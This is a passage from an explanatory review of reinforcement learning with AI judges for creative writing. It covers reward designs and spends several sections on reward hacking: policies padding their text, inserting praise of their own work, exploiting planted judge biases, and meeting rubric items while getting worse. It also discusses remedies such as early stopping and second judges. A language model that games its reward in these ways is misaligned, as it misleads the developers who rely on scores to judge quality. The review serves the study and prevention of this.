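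RLCS's win over Gemini 2.5 Pro is impressive for a 72-billion-parameter model, but the RLCS policy had specialised in this exact format and Gemini had not. Newer general-purpose models have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### A simple judge for a narrow task

Writing a Chinese greeting is a much smaller task than writing a story. People send these greetings at festivals, to congratulate someone on a new car, or to wish someone well before an operation. They are short, use many stock phrases about luck and happiness, and must suit the occasion. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write them, using two sources of reward.

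The first was a scalar reward model trained on the verdicts of several cooperating language models. One model retrieves examples of popular greetings, and two others argue for and against the greeting being judged. For example, one greeting wished a patient surgery "as gentle and smooth as a spring breeze". The model in favour praised the poetic image, while the model against said the comparison might make light of a serious operation. A judge weighs the arguments, and a final model checks its reasoning and can overrule it. This process produced the 7,896 preference pairs used to train the reward model.

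The second source was a single language model with a prompt listing the principles of a good greeting. The researchers improved the prompt by pitting this judge against a generator, which wrote subtly bad greetings, such as ones with slightly outdated phrases, for the judge to detect. When the judge missed one, feedback from the generator helped to revise the judge's prompt. The judge also rated greetings with known labels, and another model analysed its mistakes and suggested changes. The finished judge returns 1 for a good greeting and 0 for a bad one.

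The researchers tested both systems on 1,000 greetings that users had often clicked on and copied, and 1,000 that they had mostly ignored. The group of cooperating models classified 87.6% correctly, and the single judge 85.5%. The single judge was more lenient, accepting 98% of the popular greetings but also about 27% of the unpopular ones, while the group accepted about 13% of the unpopular ones. Like LitBench's votes, these clicks and copies measure popularity.

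Wei and colleagues then trained the policy with GRPO and reported an "excellence rate" for each version. The table shows the results for common requests, such as New Year greetings.

| Model | Graded by the group of models | Graded by the single judge | Graded by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 59.2% | 56.0% | 57.6% |
| SFT only | 92.0% | 92.6% | 90.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with the single judge | 92.4% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
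| SFT, then reinforcement learning with the reward model | 92.2% | 96.0% | 94.6% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with the single judge | 89.6% | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.0% | 94.2% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | 49.0% | 46.8% | 50.0% |

The best policy scored 96.6% with its own training judge, its highest score, and 95.0% with human graders. The graders came from a team of 22 trained employees and interns who worked separately from the researchers. Their grades are good evidence that the policy really improved and that a small model can match the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on this task. The policy's advantage over SFT alone was slightly larger on less common requests, where people rated 92.4% of its greetings as excellent, compared with 86.2% for SFT.

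The choice between the two rewards is much less clear. Human graders preferred the single judge to the reward model by 95.0% to 94.6%. Every percentage is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that each model wrote 500 greetings, so the difference would be two greetings. When both started from the SFT model, the reward model did better. The single judge has a practical advantage because it trained the policy successfully without SFT, whereas training with the reward model alone never converged.

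The term "excellence" also overstates what the measure requires. Graders score each greeting from 1 to 3 on language (30% of the total), creativity (30%), emotional resonance (15%), cultural appropriateness (15%) and richness of content (10%). A weighted average of at least 2 counts as excellent, so a greeting with the lowest mark for creativity and full marks for everything else would qualify with a score of 2.4.

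The separate creativity scores are a more useful measure of creativity. On the human graders' three-point scale, they rose from 1.96 before training to 2.37 with SFT and 2.65 with reinforcement learning. Of the five qualities, creativity improved the most over the original model. These results are stronger evidence of a gain in creativity than either Alibaba study offers.

The result applies only to short Chinese greetings. GPT-4o did worse than the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the test seems to depend heavily on local conventions. Wei and colleagues say that stories, poems and other languages need further study. A pass-or-fail reward may also be harder to use for stories, where two acceptable drafts can differ greatly in quality.

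### How AI companies describe their use of judges

Much of this research comes from companies that build language models for their own products. The greetings team included researchers at the Chinese company Baidu and used requests from real users.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI also used a judge to train Kimi K2, a large general-purpose model it released in 2025. For creative writing and other subjective tasks, the model compares pairs of its own answers, and the results serve as rewards. According to a tutorial by DigitalOcean, a cloud-computing company, written rubrics guide these comparisons. Some rubrics describe general values such as clarity and conversational fluency. Others are specific rules that discourage easy ways to win a comparison, such as opening an answer with praise.

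Moonshot kept updating the judge during training, using tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. The company expects better judgement on those tasks to carry over to subjective ones. This seems plausible for spotting contradictions in a plot, but it is hard to see how training on mathematics would teach a judge to recognise a cliché, such as comparing forgetting to a fog.

Two other choices in K2's training address the problems with noise and ties. For creative writing, Moonshot started with a high sampling temperature and lowered it later. The high temperature makes the answers in a group more varied. K2's training method also subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so it doesn't magnify tiny differences in score.

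Systems from 2026 have a model write new criteria for each request. *Writer-R1* (2026) generates a rubric from the user's request, and a model then scores the answer on each item and comments on its strengths and weaknesses. Adding the item scores together should produce fewer ties than giving a single overall mark. Rubrics can also include requirements besides creativity, such as length and adherence to instructions.

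*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by several of the greetings researchers, again with Baidu, combines such criteria with pairwise judging. The judge might look for atmosphere and a plot twist in a scary story, or for warmth and brevity in a greeting card. The program compares each answer with another from its group, chosen separately each time. This makes it less likely than in BRPO that one unusually good or bad reference will make a whole group useless.

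The largest UniCreative policy, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100 on WritingBench. Its biggest gain among the six subject areas was in literature and art, from 73.7 to 80.8. On Chinese greetings, its excellence rate rose from 68.0% to 93.6%. Language models graded all of these results. The greetings grader was the kind of adversarially refined judge that the earlier study had developed. The new training judge had learned partly from that study's preference data, so the two judges may well reward some of the same qualities.

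## How is a creativity reward balanced against coherence, length and instructions?

A judge that scores only creativity may reward a text that ignores the request or makes no sense, so developers usually add coherence, length and instruction-following terms to the reward. They then have to decide how much weight to give creativity relative to the other terms.

Suppose the user who wanted a metaphor for forgetting also set a ten-word limit. The librarian metaphor has 13 words, while the other three fit. As before, the judge scores the librarian 5, the purple seventeen 3, and the fog and the thief 2 each.

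### Sums, gates and adaptive penalties

A fixed weighted sum adds a set number of points for keeping to the limit. A gate multiplies the reward by a fraction, or by zero, if the answer breaks the limit. An adaptive penalty depends on the other drafts in the group. In the table, the penalty is just large enough to put the librarian draft half a point below the group's average.

| Reward | Librarian (over the limit) | Thief (within the limit) |
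|---|---|---|
| Creativity score alone | 5 | 2 |
| Sum, with 2 points for keeping the limit | 5 | 4 |
| Sum, with 4 points for keeping the limit | 5 | 6 |
| Gate that halves the reward | 2.5 | 2 |
| Gate that cuts the reward to zero | 0 | 2 |
| Adaptive penalty | 1.67 | 2 |

The thief comes out ahead only if the bonus for keeping the limit is more than three points, the gap between the two creativity scores. That gap differs between groups. A developer could choose a bonus huge enough to cover every gap, but the model would then learn little about creativity from GRPO. With a bonus of 4, the purple seventeen's advantage is 1.41 higher than the thief's. With a bonus of 20, it is only 0.13 higher, because GRPO divides by a standard deviation that now comes almost entirely from the word limit.

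A gate that cuts the reward to zero fits Huang and Rust's view that high novelty can't make up for a lack of value. However, it gives a 13-word metaphor and a 300-word one the same zero reward, so the policy gets no credit for nearly meeting the length limit.

The weights in a sum can also mislead. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into computer programs, points out that the component with the highest variance can dominate the total whatever weights the developer intended. If staying within the limit earns one point, the two terms nominally have equal weight, but the creativity scores vary nearly three times as much, so the librarian still comes first.

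*GDPO* (2026) proposes standardising each component within the group before adding them. In this example, the purple seventeen would score 0.58, the librarian −0.10 and the two clichés −0.24 each. The terms now count equally, but the metaphor that breaks the limit still scores higher than the thief. Separate standardisation makes the weights easier to interpret but doesn't guarantee that any instruction takes priority.

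### A penalty that depends on the group

*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses an adaptive penalty to guarantee that priority. The method combines two models. The first, a writing reward model trained on 200,000 human-labelled pairs, scores each answer. The labellers considered quality, style, following the prompt and the reading experience, so the score reflects general writing quality. The second model, Qwen2.5-72B, turns the request into a checklist, and an answer passes only if it satisfies every item.

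The training program then subtracts a penalty δ from every answer that failed. Suppose a group has *n* answers, of which *k* failed, *S* is the sum of all the original rewards and *v* is the highest reward among the failures. Liao and colleagues want even the best failure to end up at least γ below the new average:

*v* − δ ≤ (*S* − *k*δ)/*n* − γ

Solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (*n* × *v* + *n* × γ − *S*) / (*n* − *k*)

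In their example, three answers score 8, 8 and 3, and the second fails. With γ = 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. Subtracting it from the second score makes the rewards 8, 4 and 3. Their average is 5, so only the first answer has a positive advantage. In training, they generally set γ to 0.5, which gives a penalty of 3.33 for the metaphors.

The formula has no solution if every answer in a group fails, so the program discards that group. It also discards groups whose rewards are all very high or all very low.

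Under the rule, answers that fail always get a negative advantage, but answers that pass don't always get a positive one. After the penalty, the four metaphors average 2.17, which puts the fog and the thief slightly below average. Training therefore reinforces only the purple seventeen, because the checker cannot correct the judge's poor scoring.

A dull answer can also get a large boost if it is the only one to pass. Suppose seven of eight answers fail and score 8, while the eighth passes and scores 3. With a penalty of 9, the eighth answer's advantage is 2.65, so training would push the policy strongly towards an answer that the writing model scored low.

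### Did the adaptive penalty work?

Liao and colleagues compared RLMR with training on either reward alone and with a fixed sum. The fixed sum rescaled both rewards to between 0 and 1 and averaged them. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Reward | WritingBench (out of 10) | WriteEval wins | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
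| Constraints only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Fixed sum | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR without filtering groups | 7.34 | 9.3% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

The first two tests measure writing quality, with Claude models as graders. WriteEval is the team's own set of 890 prompts, and a model wins on a prompt if its answer beats the one that human experts picked as the best from six strong models. The other two tests measure how well a model follows instructions.

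Training on writing quality alone made the policy worse at following instructions, and its answers grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average. Training on constraints alone made its writing worse. RLMR improved both writing quality and instruction following, and beat the fixed sum in 15 of 16 comparisons across four models.

The adaptive penalty probably contributes less to the writing scores than this suggests. Without group filtering, RLMR's lead over the fixed sum on WritingBench falls from 0.80 to 0.21, while most of its lead on instructions remains. The fixed sum also used equal weights, and tuning them might have improved its results.

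People then compared the models' answers to 200 WriteEval prompts. Liao and colleagues report that RLMR won 45.5% of comparisons against the policy trained only on writing quality and 33.5% against the fixed-sum policy. The abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which equals 45.5% plus half of the remaining 54.5%. The researchers seem to have counted every comparison that RLMR didn't win as a tie, which would be right only if RLMR never lost.

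The human graders judged overall usefulness, including how much editing an answer needed, so these results don't show a gain in creativity.

One published example also casts doubt on treating every broken instruction as a complete failure. A doctor asked for a reply to a patient's thank-you letter and specified the reply's exact first and last sentences. The policy trained only on writing quality wrote a warm letter without the required opening and received 3 points. The fixed-sum policy included both sentences but wrote a formulaic letter, which received 2. A checker that failed any reply with a broken instruction would have ranked the second letter higher.

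### Putting the request into the judge

A checklist works well for word limits but poorly for requirements such as "make it frightening". In UniCreative, Wei and colleagues leave requirements like the latter to the judge. The judge's criteria for each request can cover both originality and suitability, so the judge makes part of the trade-off. The team trained the judge on LitBench's story pairs as well as the Chinese greetings.

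The judge's verdict on each pair of answers then becomes one term in a sum:

reward = (+2 for winning or −2 for losing) − 5 if the policy wrongly plans or fails to plan − length penalty

The policy should write an outline before a long text but not before a short one. The length penalty applies when a text meant to be long is too short, or one meant to be short is too long. It grows with the size of the error, up to 5 points.

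These weights are fixed, but the planning penalty is so large that the judge's preference can never make up for a planning error. A poem that wins its comparison but starts from an outline gets −3, while a poem of acceptable length that loses but doesn't start from one gets −2.

The 4- and 8-billion-parameter policies became good at choosing whether to plan. On 400 test instructions, the larger one's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 91.4%. The reward explicitly penalised the wrong choice, so we would expect this improvement from training, although Wei and colleagues call it an emergent "meta-cognitive" ability.

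The 1.7-billion-parameter policy's writing scores rose, but its accuracy fell from 64.7% to 56.8%. Wei and colleagues suggest that a small model lacks the capacity to learn both. A higher total reward can hide worse performance on one of its terms.

The evidence that the length penalty helped is also weak. The largest policy's score for meeting length requirements on WritingBench rose by 3.8 points, less than its overall gain of 5.3.

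### Keeping long stories coherent

Coherence becomes harder to maintain as a story gets longer. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) used 1,388 human-written examples of up to 4,000 words to train Qwen3.5-9B to write stories, then tested the model on requests for up to 12,000 words.

Their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, uses a rubric to award up to 100 points for six strengths, such as character depth, narrative arc and a distinctive voice, and subtract up to 151 for ten faults, including incoherence, generic language and predictability. It can also add or subtract up to 8 points for anything the rubric misses. Creativity affects several of these items, but the total measures overall story quality.

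The training program divides this total by 108, the maximum, and subtracts penalties for repetition, the wrong length and near-empty answers. It removes the quality reward from severely malformed stories. It also multiplies the result by the square root of the ratio of the story's length to the requested length, with a minimum of 0.15.

Suppose a user asks for 3,000 words and the policy writes an excellent story of half that length, which earns 54 points, or 0.5 after division. Subtracting the length penalty of 0.33 leaves 0.17, and the square root reduces this to 0.12. A full-length story with only 27 points would get 0.25, about twice as much.

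To further anchor the policy, each group contains five of its drafts and one human-written story for the same prompt. The program calculates the mean and standard deviation from the five drafts alone, uses them to compute the human story's advantage, and multiplies that advantage by at most 0.4. If the drafts all become similar, the human story still gives the policy a better example to learn from.

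GPT-5.4 graded the stories with the same rubric but without seeing the requested length:

| Model | 1,000–4,000 words requested | 4,000–8,000 | 8,000–12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.1 | 8.7 | −11.8 |
| Judge's reward, no human stories | 55.5 | 47.0 | 37.7 |
| POLARIS | 57.4 | 48.2 | 44.1 |
| Human writers | 68.1 | 68.2 | 71.4 |

Most of the gain came from the judge's reward. Adding human stories helped slightly at the trained lengths and more on the longest requests. Rajendhran and colleagues trained each version only once, though, so chance could explain some of the difference. Supervised fine-tuning on the same human stories sharply lowered the average score, to −60.6, and the model's stories were more than twice the requested length.

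POLARIS kept its quality on long requests partly by writing less, since a shorter story is easier to keep consistent. For requests of 8,000 to 12,000 words, its stories averaged 72% of the requested length, compared with 88% before training. These stories were still much longer than anything in the training data.

Two human annotators, who didn't know which model wrote each text, rated answers to creative and general writing prompts. Counting ties as half a win, POLARIS won 67.5% of comparisons with the model it started from and 51.2%, or about even, against the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The annotators praised POLARIS's voice but complained of heavy language and contradictory details, so the coherence problem remains.

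### Giving the creativity score a small weight

A different response is to rely less on the judge. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CreativeGame*, describe a system that writes browser games and improves them over several versions. Its reward guides revisions and a memory of what worked, without changing the model's weights:

reward = 0.20 × planned mechanics realised + 0.25 × structural change + 0.20 × novelty + 0.15 × creativity score + 0.10 × playability − 0.15 × cosmetic-change penalty − 0.10 × regression penalty

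A mechanic is a rule that affects play, such as what happens when the player passes a gate. The novelty term compares a game's mechanics with an archive of 774 others. The cosmetic penalty applies when a new version changes little except its appearance, and the regression penalty applies when it lacks basic features such as input handling.

A language model gives the creativity score out of 10. The program subtracts 3 and divides by 7, so a score of 7 becomes 0.57. If a game gets 0.8 for realising its plan, 0.6 for structural change, 0.7 for novelty, 0.9 for playability and no penalties, its reward is

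0.16 + 0.15 + 0.14 + 0.086 + 0.09 = 0.63

Two checks can then reduce the reward. Failing the runtime test halves it to 0.31, and scoring below 0.6 on a separate playability check multiplies it by 0.25. A game that fails both gets a reward of 0.08.

Raising the creativity score from 7 to a perfect 10 would add only 0.064, which is too little to make up for the loss when a game doesn't run.

Ma and colleagues give three reasons for the small weight. They say that GPT-class models tend to give 7 out of 10 whatever the input, that a rise from 7 to 8 can't be distinguished from noise, and that a system trained to score well with such a judge may produce games that only "sound creative". Their games scored about 7.0 on average, which fits the first reason.

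These are sensible reasons, but the results don't show that the weights produce more creative games. The main evidence is a set of case studies, such as a version of *Flappy Bird* in which clean passes change later gates. Nobody checked the scores against human judgments. The system also uses language models to plan and evaluate games, so their influence may extend beyond the 0.15 term.

### The cost of each added term

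Each term in the reward adds at least one number to tune. CreativeGame's formula has seven weights, two gate multipliers and a threshold. POLARIS has four weights and a longer list of limits and tolerances. Because of the cost, Rajendhran and colleagues left separate tests of each component to later work, so it is hard to know which components matter.

Added terms can also interfere with one another. When Rajendhran and colleagues optimised models for the rubric's strengths, the models produced purple prose, so the team added overwrought language as a fault. Short stories then had an unfair advantage because they contain fewer sentences in which the judge can find faults. A strong length penalty often made training unstable, so the team used the gentler square-root factor.

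That factor may create a new loophole. As published, the formula applies it to negative rewards as well as positive ones, so it punishes a short, bad story less than a long one. Suppose the user asks for 3,000 words and the best story the policy can write scores −54 points. At full length, the story's reward is −0.50, while a 300-word story of the same quality gets −0.22, even after the length penalty. Such low scores are probably uncommon at the trained lengths, but a policy that often got them would have an incentive to write less.

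CreativeGame's runtime test has a similar weakness. Ma and colleagues say a language model can't game the test because it runs the actual code, but it does so only when the optional browser check is on. Otherwise, it just inspects the code. Even the browser check passes any game that draws something on the screen without producing an error, including a still picture that doesn't respond to the player.

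## How do models learn to game the judge?

Reward hacking means raising the judge's score by exploiting its errors instead of improving the output. A simple example is a browser game that passes its playability check by showing a still picture. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, including those that got their scores by mistake.

### Quality, bias and noise

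Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias covers features that a judge rewards for their own sake, such as length or flattery. Noise is random variation in the judge's verdicts. Under one definition, reward hacking occurs when training raises average bias while average quality stays flat or falls.

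A short derivation shows which part training raises first. The policy that maximises average reward ÷ *c* − KL divergence gives each answer a probability proportional to *p*₀ × exp(reward/*c*), as in the derivation of DPO. If *c* is large, so that training changes the policy only slightly, this implies

change in average quality ≈ (variance of quality + covariance of quality and bias) / *c*

change in average bias ≈ (variance of bias + covariance of quality and bias) / *c*

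The variances and the covariance describe the starting model's drafts for one prompt. Noise drops out because it is unrelated to the text. The part that already varies most among the drafts therefore rises fastest during training.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 points for quality and 1 point for bias, and the two are uncorrelated. With *c* = 10, the judge's average score rises by 0.125 points, 0.025 from quality and 0.1 from bias, so four fifths of the apparent improvement is bias. This judge isn't especially bad, since its scores, ignoring noise, would correlate with true quality at 0.45, compared with 0.27 for GPT-5 in Landesberg's test on responses to the same prompt.

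Quality can even fall from the start. If the feature the judge favours is more common in weak drafts (a correlation of −0.6), quality drops by 0.005 points even though the judge's score rises by 0.065.

The approximation applies only to the start of training, and the balance probably gets worse later. Once a policy writes about as well as it can, its drafts differ little in quality, but it can always add more praise for its own work.

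### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human readers and optimised against other reward models that imitated it. As optimisation continued, the imitation's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

They describe the gold score in terms of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

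best-of-n: gold score = *d* × (α − β × *d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* × (α − β × log *d*)

The starting model scores zero. The constant α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the judge's errors cancel that benefit. Both depend on the training judge's size and how much data it was trained on. The table applies the best-of-n formula with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.4.

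| Drafts | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.07 |

The training judge's score for the selected draft rises with each row of this table, so a developer who looked only at that score would select from 1,000 drafts and lose nearly all of the gain.

Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to damage it, so the same KL divergence doesn't indicate the same amount of over-optimisation for both methods. Larger policies were no less prone to over-optimisation, since the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about as wide as for smaller ones.

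*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a new formula that includes the amount of preference data. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and training judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. Both studies measured success with a reward model instead of people, and neither specifically rewarded creativity, so the shape of the curve is a better guide to creative writing than any specific number.

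### Padding, self-praise and literary nonsense

The clearest example from creative writing is the Writing-Zero project, where Jia and colleagues found that policies exploited a scalar reward model by writing longer text and adding explanations of how well it met the request. The rewards reflected general writing preferences, not creativity.

| Model | Average length | Average added explanation | Explanation as a share of length |
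|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model trained against the scalar reward model | 1,872 | 417 | 22% |
| Writing-Zero, trained with pairwise judging | 1,292 | 58 | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1,251 | 125 | 10% |

The researchers' table gives no unit for length, and the data are mainly Chinese, so the lengths could be in characters or tokens. If the total length includes the self-justification, that text accounts for 359 of the 580 units by which the first policy's outputs were longer than Writing-Zero's.

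The fine-tuned model had no reinforcement learning, yet a tenth of its output was explanation. This suggests that the habit starts before reinforcement learning. If a policy already writes some self-praise, training only has to make it more common.

A judge can also reward text that makes no sense. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (AFP, in The Star, 2026) reports that Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich asked OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to rate short passages out of 10 for literary quality. He started with a plain description of a man walking in the rain, then replaced its words with bodily references, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon until almost no meaning remained. The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even when they reasoned first. The research has not yet been peer reviewed.

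Heilig had run a similar experiment in August 2025, soon after GPT-5's release. He argued that GPT-5's fiction was often incoherent because OpenAI had optimised it to write what other models rate highly. He inferred this from tests that show what model judges reward, but not how OpenAI trained GPT-5. A model could also pick up an overwrought style from its training texts or from human raters who skim.

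Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved in the study, told AFP that human judgment may not be so different from a model's. People sometimes admire prose they can't follow. But an automated judge used in training repeats that mistake across hundreds of thousands of drafts, whereas a human reader's mistake affects one verdict.

### Which weakness does a policy find first?

A judge may have many weaknesses that no policy ever exploits. To study which ones matter, Wang and colleagues planted some. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction following and on health questions. The reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. They tested four features (certain words, blessings, self-praise and a fixed output format) on both tasks, for a total of eight combinations.

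The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, as the covariance term predicts. On the instruction tasks, the odds of self-praise appearing in a successful early answer were about half those in an unsuccessful one, and exploitation began at step 478. For the chosen words, the odds were nearly equal, and exploitation began at step 116. Six runs are a small sample, but the pattern also held on the health questions.

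None of these runs trained on creative writing. Even so, the policies that exploited the bonus scored between 3.3 and 4.0 on WritingBench, while policies trained without the bonus scored 4.1 and 4.4. The original model scored 4.5.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict the first exploit from two measurements taken before training:

exposure = how often the policy produces a flaw × how often the judge accepts it

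Suppose a judge accepts one kind of empty answer 90% of the time, but the policy writes it only once in 10,000 attempts. The judge accepts another kind only 30% of the time, but the policy writes it once in 100. With 256 answers per training step, the policy is rewarded for the first kind about once every 43 steps and for the second about three times every four steps. The second kind should therefore dominate the policy's answers sooner, although an audit of the judge alone would rank it as the smaller problem.

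The researchers tested this on mathematics, with a small Qwen model as the policy and seven judges. The policy almost never produced the flaws on its own (19 times in 174,760 answers), so they fine-tuned it on examples that contained them. The policy then learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw to spread was the one with the highest exposure. It was the flaw the judge accepted most often in 6 of those runs, and the flaw the policy produced most often in 2.

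All 12 cases involved hard problems. When the policy rarely succeeds, an accepted fake answer may be the only one in its group to earn a reward. In the researchers' version of GRPO, a single passing answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.47, compared with 0.54 for each passing answer when six pass.

These results apply to creative writing only by analogy, but it still helps to compare exploits there by how often models already produce them. Models already pad their work and praise it, so a judge that scores either even slightly higher is at risk. Heilig's most extreme passages are a smaller danger at first, because an ordinary policy seldom writes anything like them. Milder versions, with one too many strained images, are common enough for training to reinforce.

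The speed of exploitation is less well understood. One theory is that it depends on how much more capable the judge is than the policy. Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested this on school arithmetic with judges that did not see the correct answers. These are the results for a policy with half a billion parameters over 150 steps:

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
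|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |

Accuracy never detectably rose before it fell, unlike in the curve that Gao and colleagues found. But even training this policy on the correct answers brought no detectable gain, so the lack of improvement can't be due only to the judges.

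Across 12 judge-policy pairs, judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to accept fewer new wrong answers later (a correlation of −0.69). The timing fit the theory less well. In one planned comparison, the pair with the larger capability gap reached the exploitation threshold 3.5 times sooner, whereas the theory predicts the same time or later. But 12 pairs are too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's accuracy.

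### When the rubric leaves something out

A policy can game a rubric by writing either answers that the judge wrongly credits with meeting a criterion or answers that meet every criterion but are still bad.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. They used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 only as a reference, not for training.

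To detect the first kind of cheating, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, that share grew from 39% to 65% during training. On the untrained model's answers, only about 10% of this judge's verdicts were false credits. An error rate measured before training can therefore badly understate how much of the later gain is false.

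With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% and showed no upward trend. Both judges wrongly credited a criterion when the answer met only part of it, merely implied the required point, or discussed a related topic.

The second kind of cheating persisted with the stronger judge. On medical questions, panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

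The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% covered errors and unwanted content. Listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The researchers didn't retrain with rebalanced rubrics, so the evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and they ran each setting only once.

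Better judging still reduced the fall in overall quality, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But it couldn't penalise faults that weren't in the rubric.

Fiction has the same problem. A rubric might ask for a twist, sensory detail and a distinctive voice, and a story could supply all three with clichés. Rajendhran and colleagues' rubric had a gap of this kind, and they had to add purple prose to its list of faults.

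### Which remedies work?

Most of the evidence on remedies comes from medicine, mathematics and general chat. The main exception is the evidence on pairwise comparison from Writing-Zero, where the policy trained with a pairwise judge produced 58 units of self-explanation and the other policy produced 417. The two policies also used different training algorithms, and the pairwise judge wrote critiques before scoring, so the comparison format may not explain the difference. Comparing two texts cancels a judge's bias only if the bias affects both texts equally, so a judge that likes padding can still prefer the more padded text.

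Limiting length is one response to padding, but its separate effect is largely untested. UniCreative and POLARIS both penalised texts of the wrong length, but they also made several other changes at the same time. A limit on total length also can't stop a model from shortening the story to make room for self-praise. Penalising the self-praise directly would be more precise, provided that another program can recognise it reliably.

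A second judge that never supplies the reward helps reveal gaming. Jia and colleagues' separate reward model gave only 2.83 to the scalar-trained policy whose gibberish had topped WritingBench, well below Writing-Zero's score. But a second judge may share the training judge's weaknesses. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on instruction following, the policy that learned self-praise scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general test graded by a model, while the policy trained without the bonus scored 8.5. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, also describes policies whose outputs fooled both the training judge and the reference judge.

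Early stopping uses the second judge's scores to end training near the policy's peak performance. When trained with the weaker medical judge, Mahmoud and colleagues' policy peaked at step 200 on HealthBench, an outside test, and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training judge's score did not show this decline, since it was highest at or near the end of every run.

They also found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the reference panel's peak. But the signal only detects when the policy stops learning the rubric. With the stronger judge, the signal kept improving to the end of training,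 even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric.

Limiting KL divergence seems to offer little beyond early stopping. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty raised the training judge's score at a given distance from the starting model but didn't measurably raise the gold score. This fits with the melody study by Jaques and colleagues, where some KL term was clearly better than none, because a penalty still keeps the policy from moving too far from the starting model.

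Refreshing the judge means correcting its weaknesses as the policy finds them, and one correction may not be enough. When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one flaw in four runs, the policy exploited a different flaw each time. They had predicted the new flaw in three of the runs with their exposure measure, so developers could use the measure to decide what to fix next. Heilig noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and he inferred that someone at OpenAI had trained it to recognise them. If so, the fix was too narrow, because the later models still rated his nonsense highly.

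More thorough approaches include testing the greetings judge with subtly bad examples from a generator, and updating the judge throughout training, as Moonshot does. Neither project reported a comparison with an unchanged judge. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest updating rubrics during training but didn't try it.

Human spot checks can catch a fault that every automated judge shares, if the sample is large enough. If 5% of outputs contain an exploit, reading 50 at random will turn up at least one 92% of the time. If only 1% do, the chance is about 40%. Reading the highest-scoring outputs should improve those odds, because successful exploits raise an output's score.

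An automated agent can narrow the search for signs of hacking in training logs. Wang and colleagues built one that uses only the prompts, outputs, scores and step numbers. According to *Checking the Checkers*, it flagged all six runs in which the policy had exploited a planted feature. Those features were fairly conspicuous, and a gradual drift towards strained metaphors would be harder to spot.

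## Does a more accurate judge make a better trainer?

A more accurate judge may not prevent reward hacking. Researchers have found judges that are accurate on fixed tests but train policies poorly, and judges with nearly equal accuracy that lead to opposite results.

### Accurate rankings can teach slowly

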